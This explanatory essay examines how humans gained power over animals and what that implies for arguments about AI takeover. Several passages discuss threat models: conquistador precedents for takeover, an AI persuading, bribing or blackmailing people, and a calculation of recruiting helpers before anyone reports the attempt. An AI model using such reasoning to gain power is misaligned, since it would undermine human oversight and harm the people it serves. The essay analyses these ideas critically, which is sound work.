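In 2015, Miho Nagasawa and colleagues proposed that dogs and their owners bond through the same mechanism as human mothers and babies. They measured oxytocin, a hormone involved in that mechanism, in the urine of 30 dogs and their owners before and after half an hour together. It rose in both dog and owner when the dog had spent a long time looking at its owner's face. Hand-raised wolves seldom looked their handlers in the eye, and the researchers found no such effect in them. When the team sprayed oxytocin into dogs' noses in another experiment, female dogs looked at their owners for longer, and the owners' oxytocin rose even though they had received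 none. Male dogs did not respond this way.

Nagasawa's team concluded that looking and oxytocin reinforce each other, and that this loop evolved as dogs and people lived together. Critics questioned the statistics and the comparison with wolves, for whom a direct stare is often a threat. The dogs were also pets that lived in their owners' homes, so either upbringing or ancestry could explain why they differed from the wolves. Gwendolyn Wirobski and colleagues tested this in 2021 by including hand-raised dogs that lived in packs, as the wolves in their study did. Pet dogs had higher oxytocin after contact with people, but the pack dogs' response was no stronger than the wolves'.

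The later study weakens the claim that domestication created the hormonal loop, but it does not cast doubt on dogs' attachment to people. A shepherd's control depends on that attachment more than on any particular hormone, because a dog that cares about a person's company will come back from the far side of a hill without a rope. Animals also influence their owners, who feed, house and grieve for them even though many do no work.

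### Fences, bits and control over breeding

Social habits do little to keep a hungry cow out of a wheat field. Before barbed wire was available in the 1870s, ranchers on the treeless American plains had to pay men to watch their cattle. A wire fence did the same job day and night, and it worked regardless of how the cattle responded to the rancher. A bit, the metal bar in a horse's mouth, lets a rider put painful pressure on a very sensitive part of an animal several times his weight. A well-trained horse responds to a light touch on the reins, usually because it has learned that more pressure follows if it doesn't.

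Castration makes male animals easier to handle, and it also lets the owner decide which males have offspring. Breeders can then change the animals themselves. They often predict how fast with a simple equation:

R = h²S

In the equation R = h²S, S is the difference between the average of the animals chosen as parents and the average of their whole generation. R is the change in the average from that generation to the next, and h² is the heritability, the share of the variation that parents pass on. Suppose a farmer's animals average 5 for tameness and he breeds only from a group that averages 7. If the heritability is 0.3, the next generation will average 5.6. Five generations of equally strict selection would bring the average to about 8.

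The Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness in the 1950s. He put a hand into each cage and bred only from the foxes that reacted least aggressively. Over about 40 years this produced tame foxes, some with floppy ears, patchy coats and short snouts, though nobody had selected for those features. Kathryn Lord and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that the foxes came from fur farms, where they had been bred for decades and some of these features already existed. The foxes are therefore poor evidence about how floppy ears arise, but their change in temperament is not in doubt.

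Part of a modern shepherd's apparent social skill results from physical control over the sheep's ancestors. In the fox experiment, Belyaev needed cages and the power to decide which foxes mated, but he didn't need rapport with them. His successors could then handle the descendants with kindness. Penn Museum's *Wild Animals Ain't So Wild* says more generally that people who control the mating of domestic animals can breed out the tendency to fight or flee.

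In 2021, Pablo Librado, Ludovic Orlando and colleagues used 273 ancient genomes to trace modern domestic horses to the steppe around the lower Volga and Don rivers. These horses spread across Eurasia from about 2200 BC and replaced nearly all others. In 2024, the group found that the time between generations became much shorter around the same date, which suggests that breeders had learned to make horses reproduce younger.

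In 2025, Xuexue Liu and colleagues looked at which genes had changed in horses during domestication. About 5,000 years ago, selection favoured a variant near a gene that affects anxiety in mice. A few centuries later, it strongly favoured a variant at another gene, which affects the shape of the spine and the strength of the limbs in mice. That variant went from rare to almost universal within several hundred years. The order suggests that people bred horses first for tolerance of humans and then for the ability to carry them. This interpretation is tentative, because nobody can test the temperament of Bronze Age horses and the evidence for what these genes do comes mostly from mice.

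Such tight control of breeding came late for most livestock. Larson and Fuller note that domestic sheep, goats, pigs, donkeys and camels kept interbreeding with wild relatives for thousands of years. Early herders could evidently keep and move animals long before they could control which ones mated.

Modern farms rely even more on equipment and less on animals' social behaviour. People slaughter more than 70 billion chickens a year, most of them raised in closed sheds where nobody needs the birds to follow a leader or recognise a keeper. Cages even allow people to domesticate animals that have none of the useful social habits. Golden hamsters prefer to live alone and fight when housed together, yet they have become common pets, all descended from a brother and sister that a collector took from the Syrian desert in 1930.

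### Cats, and animals that partly domesticated themselves

Cats fit poorly into every list of social conditions for domestication. Their wild ancestors hunt alone, with no herd to stay with and no leader for a person to replace. Galton admitted that cats were an exception. They apparently came to early farming villages for the mice in the grain stores, and the farmers had good reason to let them stay.

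Cats can hunt mice in villages without becoming domestic. Genetic studies show that the small cats living around villages in ancient China were leopard cats, a different species from the domestic cat. They stayed near people for more than 3,000 years but never became domestic, and they went back to living apart from people before domestic cats arrived from the west.

Until recently people had little control over domestic cats either. Cats mostly chose their own mates, found much of their own food and came when called only if they wanted to. Owners now decide whether a cat goes outdoors and whether it breeds, but they do this by keeping it inside and neutering it, not through its social behaviour. Cats' attachment to people makes them pleasant to live with, but it gives owners far less control over them than a shepherd has over a dog.

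Some researchers see domestication as a relationship that benefits both species. Zeder (2015), in *Core questions in domestication research*, defines it as a mutualism in which each species evolves in response to the other. Dogs are a good example. Larson and Fuller suggest that some wolves began following hunters' camps, as certain wolves in North America follow migrating caribou, and slowly became a separate population before anyone tried to breed them.

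Animals can also change without deliberate breeding. *A longitudinal study of phenotypic changes in early domestication of house mice* followed wild mice living in a barn that people visited regularly. Over the years, white patches of fur became more common and the mice's heads became shorter, though nobody chose which mice bred. The study followed a single population, so inbreeding or chance could have contributed.

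Other animals can also be domesticators. *Domestication via the commensal pathway in a fish-invertebrate mutualism* describes a reef fish that grows algae and shelters swarms of tiny shrimp-like animals. The fish chases away the swarms' predators, and the swarms' waste fertilises the algae. Like the ants that keep aphids, the fish needs no plan, which suggests that a species can at least begin to domesticate another with very little intelligence.

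Whether livestock gained from domestication depends on whether we count their numbers or consider how individual animals fare. There are vastly more cattle than there ever were aurochs, their wild ancestors, the last of which died in Poland in 1627. But most bull calves die young, and a calf does not benefit from belonging to a numerous species. Mutual benefit is also compatible with dominance, because even where humans and their livestock both multiplied, humans decided when the animals would die.

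### How much of this control is social

Social handling matters most when people have to move animals across open land. One trained dog can bring in 80 sheep that a person on foot could hardly catch one at a time. Where the animals' habits help less, people make up for it with effort or equipment. Galton describes Sámi herders in northern Scandinavia who had to follow their reindeer between the mountains and the sea, and used a lasso to catch even fairly tame ones for milking. On large Australian cattle stations, people herd with helicopters. The pilots have almost no rapport with the cattle, but they still move them by entering their flight distance from the right side.

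Keeping animals in, choosing their mates and killing them depend much more on physical means. A flock that willingly follows its shepherd to the slaughterhouse saves him trouble, but he could also take it there by lorry. Without fences, knives and control over mating, people would have herds more like the Sámi's reindeer than modern dairy cattle. Social skill made keeping livestock much easier, especially at the beginning, but it accounts for only part of the power people now have over these animals.

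Some of this social control takes little general intelligence. A few lines of instructions can steer a simulated flock, a wheeled robot can herd ducks, and a scented machine can mislead cockroaches. These methods work without any understanding of what the animals want, because sheep, ducks and cockroaches react predictably to threats and companions, and someone has worked out how. Shepherds bred sheepdogs for herding, so the dogs inherit much of their skill. Deciding to keep a flock, finding it enough to eat through the winter and choosing which lambs to breed from all take harder thinking.

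## Social skill toward the dominated and cooperation among the dominant

People use the term "social intelligence" for both social skill toward the dominated and cooperation among the dominant, but either ability can exist without the other. A swindler working alone can control his victims, and an army that starves out a city needs discipline in its own ranks but no influence over the people inside the walls.

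In the online discussion *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, one commenter argues that the human "superpower" is to remember a great deal and cooperate with other humans on a large scale, including by teaching. The opening post points out that chimpanzees are cleverer than lions and leopards but have no power over them, and are sometimes killed by them. Chimpanzees are also skilled at forming alliances and deceiving rivals within their own groups, so social cunning within a species does not automatically bring power over other species.

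### Five cases compared

The table gives a rough judgement of how much each factor contributed to human power in five cases.

| Case | Physical means | Social skill used on them | Cooperation among humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammoths | Large | None known | Probably large |
| Chimpanzees | Large | Very small in the wild | Large |
| Sheep | Large | Considerable | Considerable |
| Dogs | Considerable | Large | Small for one dog, larger for a breed |
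| Neanderthals | Uncertain | Unknown | Probably important |

Mammoth hunters relied on weapons, and there is no sign that they ever tamed or commanded a mammoth. Mammoths weighed several tonnes, and attacking one alone would have been extremely dangerous, so the hunters probably worked in groups, although nobody knows how they divided the tasks.

People get most of their power over wild chimpanzees from hunting and forest clearance, which require hardly any rapport with the animals but a great deal of organisation among people.

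Sheep farmers rely on fences and controlled breeding as well as the animals' social habits. One family can look after a small flock, but herders usually have to agree with their neighbours about pasture and defend their animals against thieves.

People control dogs partly with leads and selective breeding, but largely through training and attachment. Cooperation among people matters least here because one person can train a dog, although creating a breed usually takes many breeders who exchange animals and select for the same traits.

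In the case of Neanderthals, there is stronger evidence that modern humans benefited from contact among their own bands than that they had better weapons. Nobody knows whether modern humans ever bargained with Neanderthals or deceived them.

Cooperation therefore contributed in all three well-understood cases (chimpanzees, sheep and dogs) and probably in the other two. Social skill with the animals matters mainly where people want them alive and compliant. Ivory hunters need no rapport with Asian elephants, but a mahout, who rides and works one, spends years learning to manage it. Broiler chickens are an exception, since farmers want them alive for a time but have little reason to win their trust.

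The table is better evidence about social skill toward animals than about cooperation or tools. People cooperate and use tools in almost everything they do, including projects that fail, so finding both in every row does not show how much difference either made. Social skill varies from row to row, and people killed or displaced huge numbers of animals without it.

### Why people do not persuade animals

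Humans took over most of the Earth's land without talking to the other animals living there. This might seem to suggest that an agent more capable than humans could do the same to them, without needing to persuade anyone.

People could not have persuaded animals, because animals do not understand language. A hunter cannot offer a mammoth safe passage in exchange for its calf, or promise a herd its neighbors' pasture if it helps drive them out. Persuasion of animals would be rare however well persuasion works on beings who understand language, so its rarity is hardly any evidence about how useful it would be against humans.

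Grace (2023) makes a similar point about the saying that powerful AI would no more trade with people than people trade with ants. She argues that ants could do work worth paying for, such as cleaning inside pipes or chasing other insects off crops. A colony of a million ants eats about two kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 as sugar, and Grace guesses that for $5 a day it could clean the floor of a small cafeteria. People don't hire ants because they can't make ants understand what they want done or that payment would follow. They can't even arrange to leave a plate of honey in the garden in exchange for the ants leaving the house.

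Her prices are guesses, but the argument does not depend on them. She uses it to suggest that AI might find people worth trading with, since AI and people can communicate. Being able to communicate would also let an AI system bribe and threaten people.

Some exchange is possible without language. Macaques at a temple in Bali steal tourists' glasses and give them back for food, and a trainer can reward a dog for sitting. Both work because the reward is present or follows at once. Language allows offers about next year, places neither side can see, and what a third party will do.

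People also use some animals to control others, such as dogs to herd sheep and trained elephants to subdue newly caught ones. Dogs are the closest thing to an ally in the table, but it took generations of breeding to make good sheepdogs, whereas a human ally can join after a few days of talks.

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski overlooks this difference in *Superintelligence*, a 2016 talk against fears of superintelligent AI. He says that the physicist Stephen Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed, could not have got an unwilling cat into a carrier, however well he understood cats. An AI system on a server would have no body and would have to talk people into doing what it wanted. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, replies in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) that "humans aren't cats". People act on abstract ideas and chains of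 reasoning, so someone can persuade, hire or blackmail them through speech or text alone. Hawking could have asked another person to put the cat in the carrier.

Cegłowski's other example is the "Emu War" of 1932, in which Australian soldiers with machine guns tried to get rid of emus that were damaging crops, but gave up when the birds scattered. The government later paid bounties, and hunters killed tens of thousands of emus. MIRI argues that repeated encounters favour the more intelligent side because it can change its methods, as people did with rats when they switched from clubs to traps and poison. The Emu War shows that superior weapons can fail at first, but bounty hunting, which worked better, required no more rapport with the birds than the soldiers' method did.

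### Three conquests that depended on allies

Conquests among humans show what happens when the stronger side can talk to those it wants to dominate. Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Impacts essay *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* describes three such conquests from the early sixteenth century.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec Empire had several million people, more than 200,000 of them in its island capital, Tenochtitlan. On the way there, Cortés fought some local peoples and allied with others. He took the emperor hostage and tried to rule through him, but in the summer of 1520 the city's people rose up and drove the Spaniards out with heavy losses. When Cortés attacked again in 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors.

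Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca Empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and an epidemic. He invited the emperor Atahualpa to a meeting, captured him in an ambush, and gave orders through him for months before killing him. Some Inca generals then helped Pizarro take the capital, Cuzco, and the Spaniards ruled through a puppet emperor, Manco Inca. Manco later rebelled and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he failed to retake Cuzco.

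Afonso de Albuquerque set out to seize the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean for Portugal. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and some of his enemies had more cannons than he did. He too relied on local allies. Kokotajlo writes that Albuquerque completed the plan by 1513, but this overstates his success, because Albuquerque failed to take Aden that year and did not secure Hormuz until 1515.

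Kokotajlo thinks that better ships, armour and guns explain only part of this success. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment and trained them to use it. He attributes the rest to "diplomatic and strategic cunning", which the conquerors had gained from earlier conquests. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he calls military takeover "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". Each victory brings new allies, who help to win the next battle, so a small force does not have to defeat everyone at once.

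Historians put more emphasis on what the allies wanted. The archaeologist David Carballo, in Oxford University Press' *Native conquistadors* (2021), argues that the conquest of Mexico would have been impossible without native help, above all from Tlaxcala, a state that had resisted the Aztecs for decades. The Tlaxcalans supplied tens of thousands of experienced warriors, food, and a refuge after the defeat in Tenochtitlan. Discover's *The Fall of the Aztec Empire* reports that they fought Cortés for about 20 days before agreeing to a truce, so he did not win them over by talk alone. He had first heard of them from another local people, the Totonac, and Carballo says in the same article that Cortés "was being coached all the time by Native peoples themselves".

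Even the Aztecs' own alliance split. In their introduction to Alva Ixtlilxochitl's *The Native Conquistador* (2015), Amber Brian, Bradley Benton and Pablo García Loaeza describe how the ruler of Tetzcoco, one of the alliance's founding cities, fled to Tenochtitlan while several of his brothers joined the Spaniards. Cortés made one of the brothers, Tecocoltzin, the new ruler, and Tecocoltzin persuaded his people to fight. Local leaders therefore did much of the persuading, among people who already trusted them.

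The surviving accounts are biased. Cortés had invaded without permission and wrote to the Spanish king to justify it, while native cities later exaggerated their own loyalty when they asked the Crown for privileges. But Cortés told the king how valuable Tetzcoco's help had been, even though he had good reason to take the credit himself. *New World Allies of the Conquistadors* (Far Outliers, 2012) includes a passage in which the historian Matthew Restall describes a native support force that greatly outnumbered the Spaniards. The allies' importance is much better established than the exact size of their armies.

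This evidence weakens the claim that the Spaniards won through exceptional cunning. Many of their allies had wanted to overthrow the Aztecs for years and saw the newcomers as useful, so Cortés only had to recognize how he could use existing grievances such as the Tlaxcalans'. Carballo suggests that the allies also did not expect the direct rule Spain later imposed, because central Mexican states usually demanded tribute from those they conquered and left local politics alone.

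Smallpox is another possible explanation for the Spanish victories in the Americas. It reached central Mexico in 1520 and killed many people, including the new Aztec emperor. Kokotajlo replies that it also killed Cortés's allies and that disease played no part in Albuquerque's success. But Albuquerque's success is weaker evidence than it seems, because he took ports while Cortés and Pizarro took whole empires.

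Not every expedition succeeded. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom the governor of Cuba had sent to arrest Cortés in 1520, led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four survived. Kokotajlo acknowledges that he is not a historian and that three cases prove nothing about AI.

### What conquests among humans can show

The conquests show that a small group can gain power over a far larger population when it can communicate with that population and the population is divided. They do not show what greater intelligence adds, because the conquerors had the same kind of brains as the people they conquered. The human–animal cases involve a large difference in intelligence but no shared language. No known case combines a large difference in intelligence with a shared language, which is the combination people worry about with AI.

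*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay written with extensive help from AI, treats human dominance over animals and the victories of Cortés and Pizarro as examples of a more capable agent taking control. This makes the historical record look more uniform than it is. Guns gave people power over gorillas without help from any gorillas, but the Spaniards could not have taken Tenochtitlan without their Tlaxcalan allies.

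Conquest also makes it harder to separate social skill toward the dominated from cooperation among the dominant. The Tlaxcalans were Cortés's enemies in September 1519, his allies weeks later, and subjects of Spain after the war, although they kept some autonomy. Winning them over was cooperation among the dominant at the time, but it became a step towards dominating them. Sheep never have this double role, because shepherds don't need the agreement of some sheep to control others.

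### Why clever people often fail to control others

Persuasion may still be an unreliable way to gain power. In "AI Can't Beat Stupid" (*The New Atlantis*, 2023), Adam Elkus argues that stories of AI takeover treat people as easy to manipulate, when they are the greatest source of what the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz called "friction", the many ways the world disrupts a plan. Vladimir Putin planned the 2022 invasion of Ukraine with a small circle of advisers, depended on informants and officers who told their superiors what they wanted to hear, and badly underestimated how hard Ukrainians would fight. Elkus also points to American health authorities' failure, despite their expertise, to get the public to wear masks during the Covid-19 pandemic.

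People can also manipulate systems meant to manage them. Elkus describes Uber and Lyft drivers who worked together to trick the companies' software into raising prices. He argues that stories of AI takeover leave out the ways people would obstruct it, though he does not claim that such cases decisively refute the possibility.

Kokotajlo's own cases support part of this argument. Cortés managed to rule through a captive emperor for only about seven months, and Pizarro's puppet ruler turned against the Spaniards. But the mask example is a poor guide to conquest, because health authorities needed most of the public to comply, while Cortés needed only enough support to win. He never won over most of Mexico, where many cities stayed loyal to Tenochtitlan or tried to remain neutral.

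Someone who needs only a few helpers can also tolerate many refusals, provided that nobody raises the alarm. Suppose each person approached has a 1 per cent chance of agreeing to help and a 5 per cent chance of reporting the attempt. After 300 approaches, the chance that at least one person has agreed is about 95 per cent. But the chance that someone agrees before anyone reports the attempt is only one in six. People who resent their rulers are often more likely to help and less likely to warn them. The Tlaxcalans, for example, had fought the Aztecs for decades and had little reason to protect the emperor from Cortés.

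## Whether technology and cooperation can be separated as causes

Cortés's soldiers fought with steel swords and guns that none of them had invented and few could have made. European smiths had learned from earlier smiths how to forge steel, and gunpowder had come from China. The weapons did physical damage, but making them required knowledge passed on by other people. If every technology depends on other people in this way, the choice between a technological and a social explanation of human power looks like a false one.

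*The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* notes that people arrived at even the modern paper clip and dinner fork only after a series of worse versions. *The origins of human cumulative culture* argues that the mental abilities behind such improvement evolved among hunter-gatherers who cooperated with unrelated people and moved often between camps.

Cooperation depends on technology too. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) points out that people today coordinate through instant messaging and banks, while a Stone Age genius might have had only an occasional meeting of several tribes. Her point is that modern people's power does not come from individual intelligence, so she does not try to separate the effects of invention and coordination.

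This argument links technology to social learning and to cooperation within the dominant group, but not to social skill in dealing with the animals it dominates. For example, a gunsmith needs teachers and steel suppliers, but does not need to understand gorillas or win their trust.

### A hunting bow from materials to use

*Orb-web spider Argiope (Araneidae) as indigenous arrow poison of G/ui and G//ana* describes how the G/ui and G//ana San of the Kalahari make a small hunting bow. A hunter cuts a stem from one particular shrub, smooths it with a knife and heats it to remove the bark. He shapes it by repeatedly rubbing in animal fat, letting it dry and bending it. For the string, he dries sinew from the neck of a gemsbok, a large antelope, then wets and rolls it. One hunter said his bow was about 20 years old.

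A bow stores energy as the archer slowly bends it, then releases that energy much faster than an arm could. *Causal Cognition, Force Dynamics and Early Hunting Technologies* contrasts this with a spear-thrower, which only gives the arm better leverage. It estimates that people in Africa were probably hunting with bows by 70,000 to 64,000 years ago. This part of the explanation is purely physical, since a stolen bow stores as much energy as one the archer made.

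The arrow has a tip, a short poisoned link shaft and a main shaft made from a sorghum stalk. When it hits an animal, the tip and link shaft stay in the wound and the main shaft falls off. The hunter finds the main shaft, knows that he has hit the animal, and keeps the shaft for another arrow. He follows the animal's tracks while the poison takes effect.

Hardly any of this is obvious from the materials. Someone has to learn which shrub to cut, that a certain spider is a source of poison, and where on the arrow the poison goes. Tracking a wounded antelope also takes years of practice.

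A hunter can make and shoot a bow alone, but his methods and materials often come from others. *Traditional Glue, Adhesive and Poison Used for Composite Weapons by Ju/’hoan San* reports that hunters at three villages in Namibia applied poison in the same way and made weapons of a standard form, although their poison recipes differed slightly. The study attributes this uniformity partly to gift exchange, sharing and the freedom to move between bands. Hunters traditionally were also not confined to their own band's territory, so they had many chances to see how others worked.

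The most distant helpers are the people who made the metal. The G/ui and G//ana hammer their arrowheads from scrap steel nails and wire, which they find in places such as mining areas. Miners, steelworkers and lorry drivers had to cooperate to get a nail to the Kalahari, but the hunter never had to meet them. Ju/'hoan hunters have also replaced bone points with metal ones, and some now carry their arrows in plastic pipes.

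### Why causes that multiply have no fixed shares

It may be impossible to say how much of the hunter's success is due to his equipment and how much to other people. Lewontin (2006) explains this kind of problem in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, a paper on genetics first published in 1974. If two men build a wall by laying bricks, we can measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. Lewontin thinks it even more absurd to say how many inches of a man's height come from his genes and how many from his environment.

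Know-how and cooperation often depend on each other to produce power, so their contributions can be hard to separate. Suppose a group's power equals its know-how multiplied by its cooperation, and each rises from 1 to 10. Power then rises from 1 to 100. If know-how rises first, it adds 9 and cooperation adds the other 90. If cooperation rises first, these amounts are swapped.

| Order | Credit to know-how | Credit to cooperation |
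|---|---|---|
| Know-how rises first | 9 | 90 |
| Cooperation rises first | 90 | 9 |
| Average of the two orders | 49.5 | 49.5 |

Game theorists call this average the Shapley value and use it to divide the proceeds of joint work. The convention is reasonable, but no observation of groups or their tools could show that 49.5 is the true contribution of either factor.

Another convention divides the credit in proportion to the logarithm of the amount by which each factor multiplied power. In the example above, this also gives equal shares, because both factors rose tenfold. But if know-how rises a hundredfold while cooperation only doubles, know-how gets about 75 per cent of the credit under the Shapley value and about 87 per cent under the logarithmic method.

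Knowing which factor rose first in history would not help either. If know-how rose first, the later rise in cooperation added 90 points only because know-how was already at 10. A group with both factors at 10 would lose 90 of its 100 points if either one fell back to 1. The claim that humans would have only a tenth of their power without technology and the same claim about cooperation could therefore both be true.

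The difficulty disappears if the effects add up, as Lewontin acknowledges. If power were know-how plus cooperation, it would rise from 2 to 20, and each factor would contribute 9 in either order. Some hunting comes close to this, since two trappers who check separate lines of snares catch about twice as much as one. But in a bison drive, half the people needed to hold the herd might catch nothing. Multiplication is only a rough model of such cases, but any model in which one factor affects how much the other adds has the same problem.

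Scientists often ask instead how much of the variation within a population is associated with each cause. They usually answer with a statistical method called analysis of variance. Lewontin objects that the result depends on which combinations of causes are common in that population.

Suppose that a group's power is the product of its know-how and its cooperation, that each can be either 1 or 10, and that all four combinations are equally common. Analysis of variance then attributes about 37 per cent of the variation in power to know-how, the same to cooperation, and the rest to the interaction between them. If instead nine groups in ten score 10 for cooperation, whatever their know-how, know-how's share rises to 82 per cent and cooperation's falls to 11 per cent, although power still depends on both in the same way. An archaeologist who studied mostly well-organised societies might therefore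 conclude that cooperation hardly mattered.

Choosing a standard population does not avoid this, because different choices can give different answers and nothing in the method makes one of them correct. *Diversity and its causes*, a later discussion of Lewontin's work, lists several candidates, including an even spread of all combinations, a spread chosen to suit the researcher's interests, and the spread that actually occurred.

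Some questions about causes do have definite answers. Lewontin distinguishes causes that work together from alternative causes. For example, a single rare gene can cause a disorder in some patients while others have it for different reasons. Similarly, an archaeologist can ask whether a particular herd went over a cliff because hunters drove it or because a storm frightened it.

### Whose know-how and whose cooperation

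Even if we cannot divide the credit for a technology, we can also ask what someone needs in order to use it. Know-how may have a social origin even when one person can use it. A lone hunter can fire a rifle that took a whole society to make. Grace gives the example of a factory, whose owner can use its builders' knowledge without having it.

A person who takes over a technology may keep its power for an afternoon or for decades, depending on how long they can go without supplies and repairs from others. A Kalahari hunter who runs out of nails can go back to bone points. A rifle without cartridges is little better than a club, so its owner has to stay on good terms with someone who sells them. A factory owner needs workers who know how to run the machines.

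It also matters whose cooperation a person needs. Ivory hunters need none from elephants, but would-be rulers usually need a great deal from the people they want to rule. In March 1920, soldiers seized Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp head of the German government. Civil servants refused to carry out his orders, workers held a general strike, and the coup collapsed within days.

A dominated group needs more than usefulness to have this kind of leverage. Dairy farmers depend on their cows, but the cows cannot agree to withhold their milk until conditions improve. The Berlin workers could stop Kapp because they understood what he needed and could refuse it together. Since a strike works by withholding needed labour, a would-be ruler who could replace the workers with machines would have much less to fear from one.

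### Getting know-how from outside

How much know-how outsiders can get depends partly on what its owners have written down. *The cultural evolution of technology* estimates that an instruction manual for Inuit technology would run to hundreds of pages. Even a manual that long might leave out skills that its authors had never put into words. The physical chemist Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge.

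In 1971 the sociologist Harry Collins began visiting British laboratories that were building TEA lasers, a new kind that used carbon dioxide at atmospheric pressure. At that pressure, electricity tends to arc through the gas instead of spreading evenly. The inventors, at a Canadian defence laboratory, had prevented this by using pulses too short for an arc to form. The laser was not especially expensive, at £500 to £2,000, and someone who had built the simpler type before could build another in a few days.

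Yet Collins (1974) reports in *The TEA Set* that nobody he spoke to had managed to build a TEA laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. Those who succeeded learned by visiting or telephoning laboratories that already had a working laser, or from scientists who moved between laboratories. One group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to work and gave up.

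Even a visit was often not enough, because the people with working lasers did not fully understand them. One scientist told Collins that he had four contradictory theories of how they worked. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. A group that tried to machine them could not overcome the difficulties. But another British laboratory built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American one built a working laser with lengths of aluminium banister rail as electrodes.

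Some of the missing knowledge was merely secret. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory said a published article always proves that its authors did something but never includes enough detail for readers to repeat it. Another scientist said he had always told visitors "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". The failures are therefore better evidence that people often don't write know-how down than that it can't be written down.

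Once someone identifies a piece of tacit knowledge, it may be easy to state. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins explains that the wire between a laser's large capacitor and its top electrode had to be short, because a long wire kept the current from rising fast enough. Visitors to a working laboratory saw the capacitor mounted on a frame close to the electrode. People who had only a circuit diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, and their lasers failed, which one sentence of advice would have prevented.

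Written instructions did improve. Collins mentions a later article with scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory set out to follow it, but first telephoned the authors to check the measurements, and after the call decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium. Collins did not yet know whether the laboratory would succeed.

Outsiders can also rediscover know-how that they cannot get from written sources. Collins accepts that someone might reinvent the laser without any help, and notes that a British and a French laboratory were no more than six months behind the Canadians in building the more advanced type. But these were laser specialists who had the right equipment and were only a short step from the invention. The Polar Inuit, who had lost their kayak makers, could not reinvent the kayak in 40 years. Rediscovery can be slow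 even for specialists. Western physicists took about twenty years to repeat Russian measurements on sapphire, partly because they lacked unwritten know-how about the method.

Other know-how is hard to get from a book because it takes practice. *An empirical comparison of knowledge and skill* tested what 43 Tsimane' people in Bolivia knew about making an arrow or a bag, and how skilled they were at making one. It found no association between knowledge and skill. The sample is too small to rule out an association, but the result fits the everyday experience that someone can describe a craft well and still be bad at it.

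Collins later argued that a very important form of tacit knowledge belongs to a society as a whole and that individuals draw on it, as Keith Taber explains in his review of Collins's book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*. Knowing how to haggle without giving offence might be an example. Such customs differ between places and change over time, so an outsider would have trouble keeping up with them without taking part. This makes social know-how harder to learn from outside than the right length for a wire, which stays the same whatever people think.

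The British physicists could learn from the Canadian laboratory without joining it, but only if its scientists talked to them. They already shared a language and scientific training with those scientists, which many outsiders would not. Getting help also depended on how much of a threat they seemed. British university laboratories were guarded with one another because they were competing, although one of them could have saved another about six months and £2,000 by discussing the electrodes. The British laboratory most willing to help was a government defence laboratory, which was so far ahead that it had little to fear from the others.

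## The argument about AI once culture is counted

Premise 2 of the human–animal argument is that humans dominate other animals because they are more intelligent. If people owe most of their power to what societies have accumulated, that premise is misleading unless "intelligence" covers everything people have learned from one another. Several writers on AI have objected to the argument on these grounds, and its defenders have replied to most of these objections.

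### Clever animals and untaught people

Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. He adds that a single person without help or education would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

The first example shows that a lead in intelligence does not always bring dominance. A defender of the argument can reply that the lead matters only once it takes a species past some threshold, such as the point where know-how begins to accumulate. This reply preserves the claim about the human past but weakens the inference to AI, because an AI system cleverer than people might have no more power over them than chimpanzees have over mice. The opening post of *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* accepts that a second threshold might separate people from AI, but finds no good reason to be 90 per cent confident of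 it.

The second example is less of a problem for the argument, since nobody plans to build an AI system without teaching it anything. Carlsmith puts more weight on another difference. Chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolution of humans, whereas people will control much of the process that produces AI, though perhaps not well enough.

He also accepts that the most powerful human actors have been groups equipped with technology, such as countries and companies. But AI systems could form groups and invent technology too. Human companies are limited by what their human staff can do and are guided in important ways by human values, but neither would be true of a company made up entirely of AI systems.

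### Chollet and Yudkowsky on where intelligence lies

François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, made a more sweeping objection in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical runaway process in which an AI system designs a better one, which designs a better one still. Chollet argued that human intelligence lies mostly outside the brain, in books, mathematics, tools and other people. A clever person raised in the jungle would be "but a hairless ape", and an AI system with a superhuman brain would likewise be limited by its surroundings. He added that people with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world. He therefore expected civilisation as a whole to produce better AI, at a fairly steady pace.

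*The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) draws a similar distinction between intelligence, an individual's cognitive capacity, and "techne", a more general ability to solve problems with the help of things such as tools.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, answered Chollet in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He argues that human geniuses are a poor guide to what is possible, because Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger than other people's or 10,000 times faster. He also argues that people cannot differ much in their basic mental machinery. If an ability needed ten genetic parts, each found in half the population, only about one person in 1,000 would have all ten. Natural selection could hardly build anything complicated from such rare combinations, so nearly everyone must share the same complicated parts.

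This is a good answer to the point about high IQs. It also answers Grace's observation that Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world. But it does not address Chollet's main claim, since Einstein also learned most of his physics from other people.

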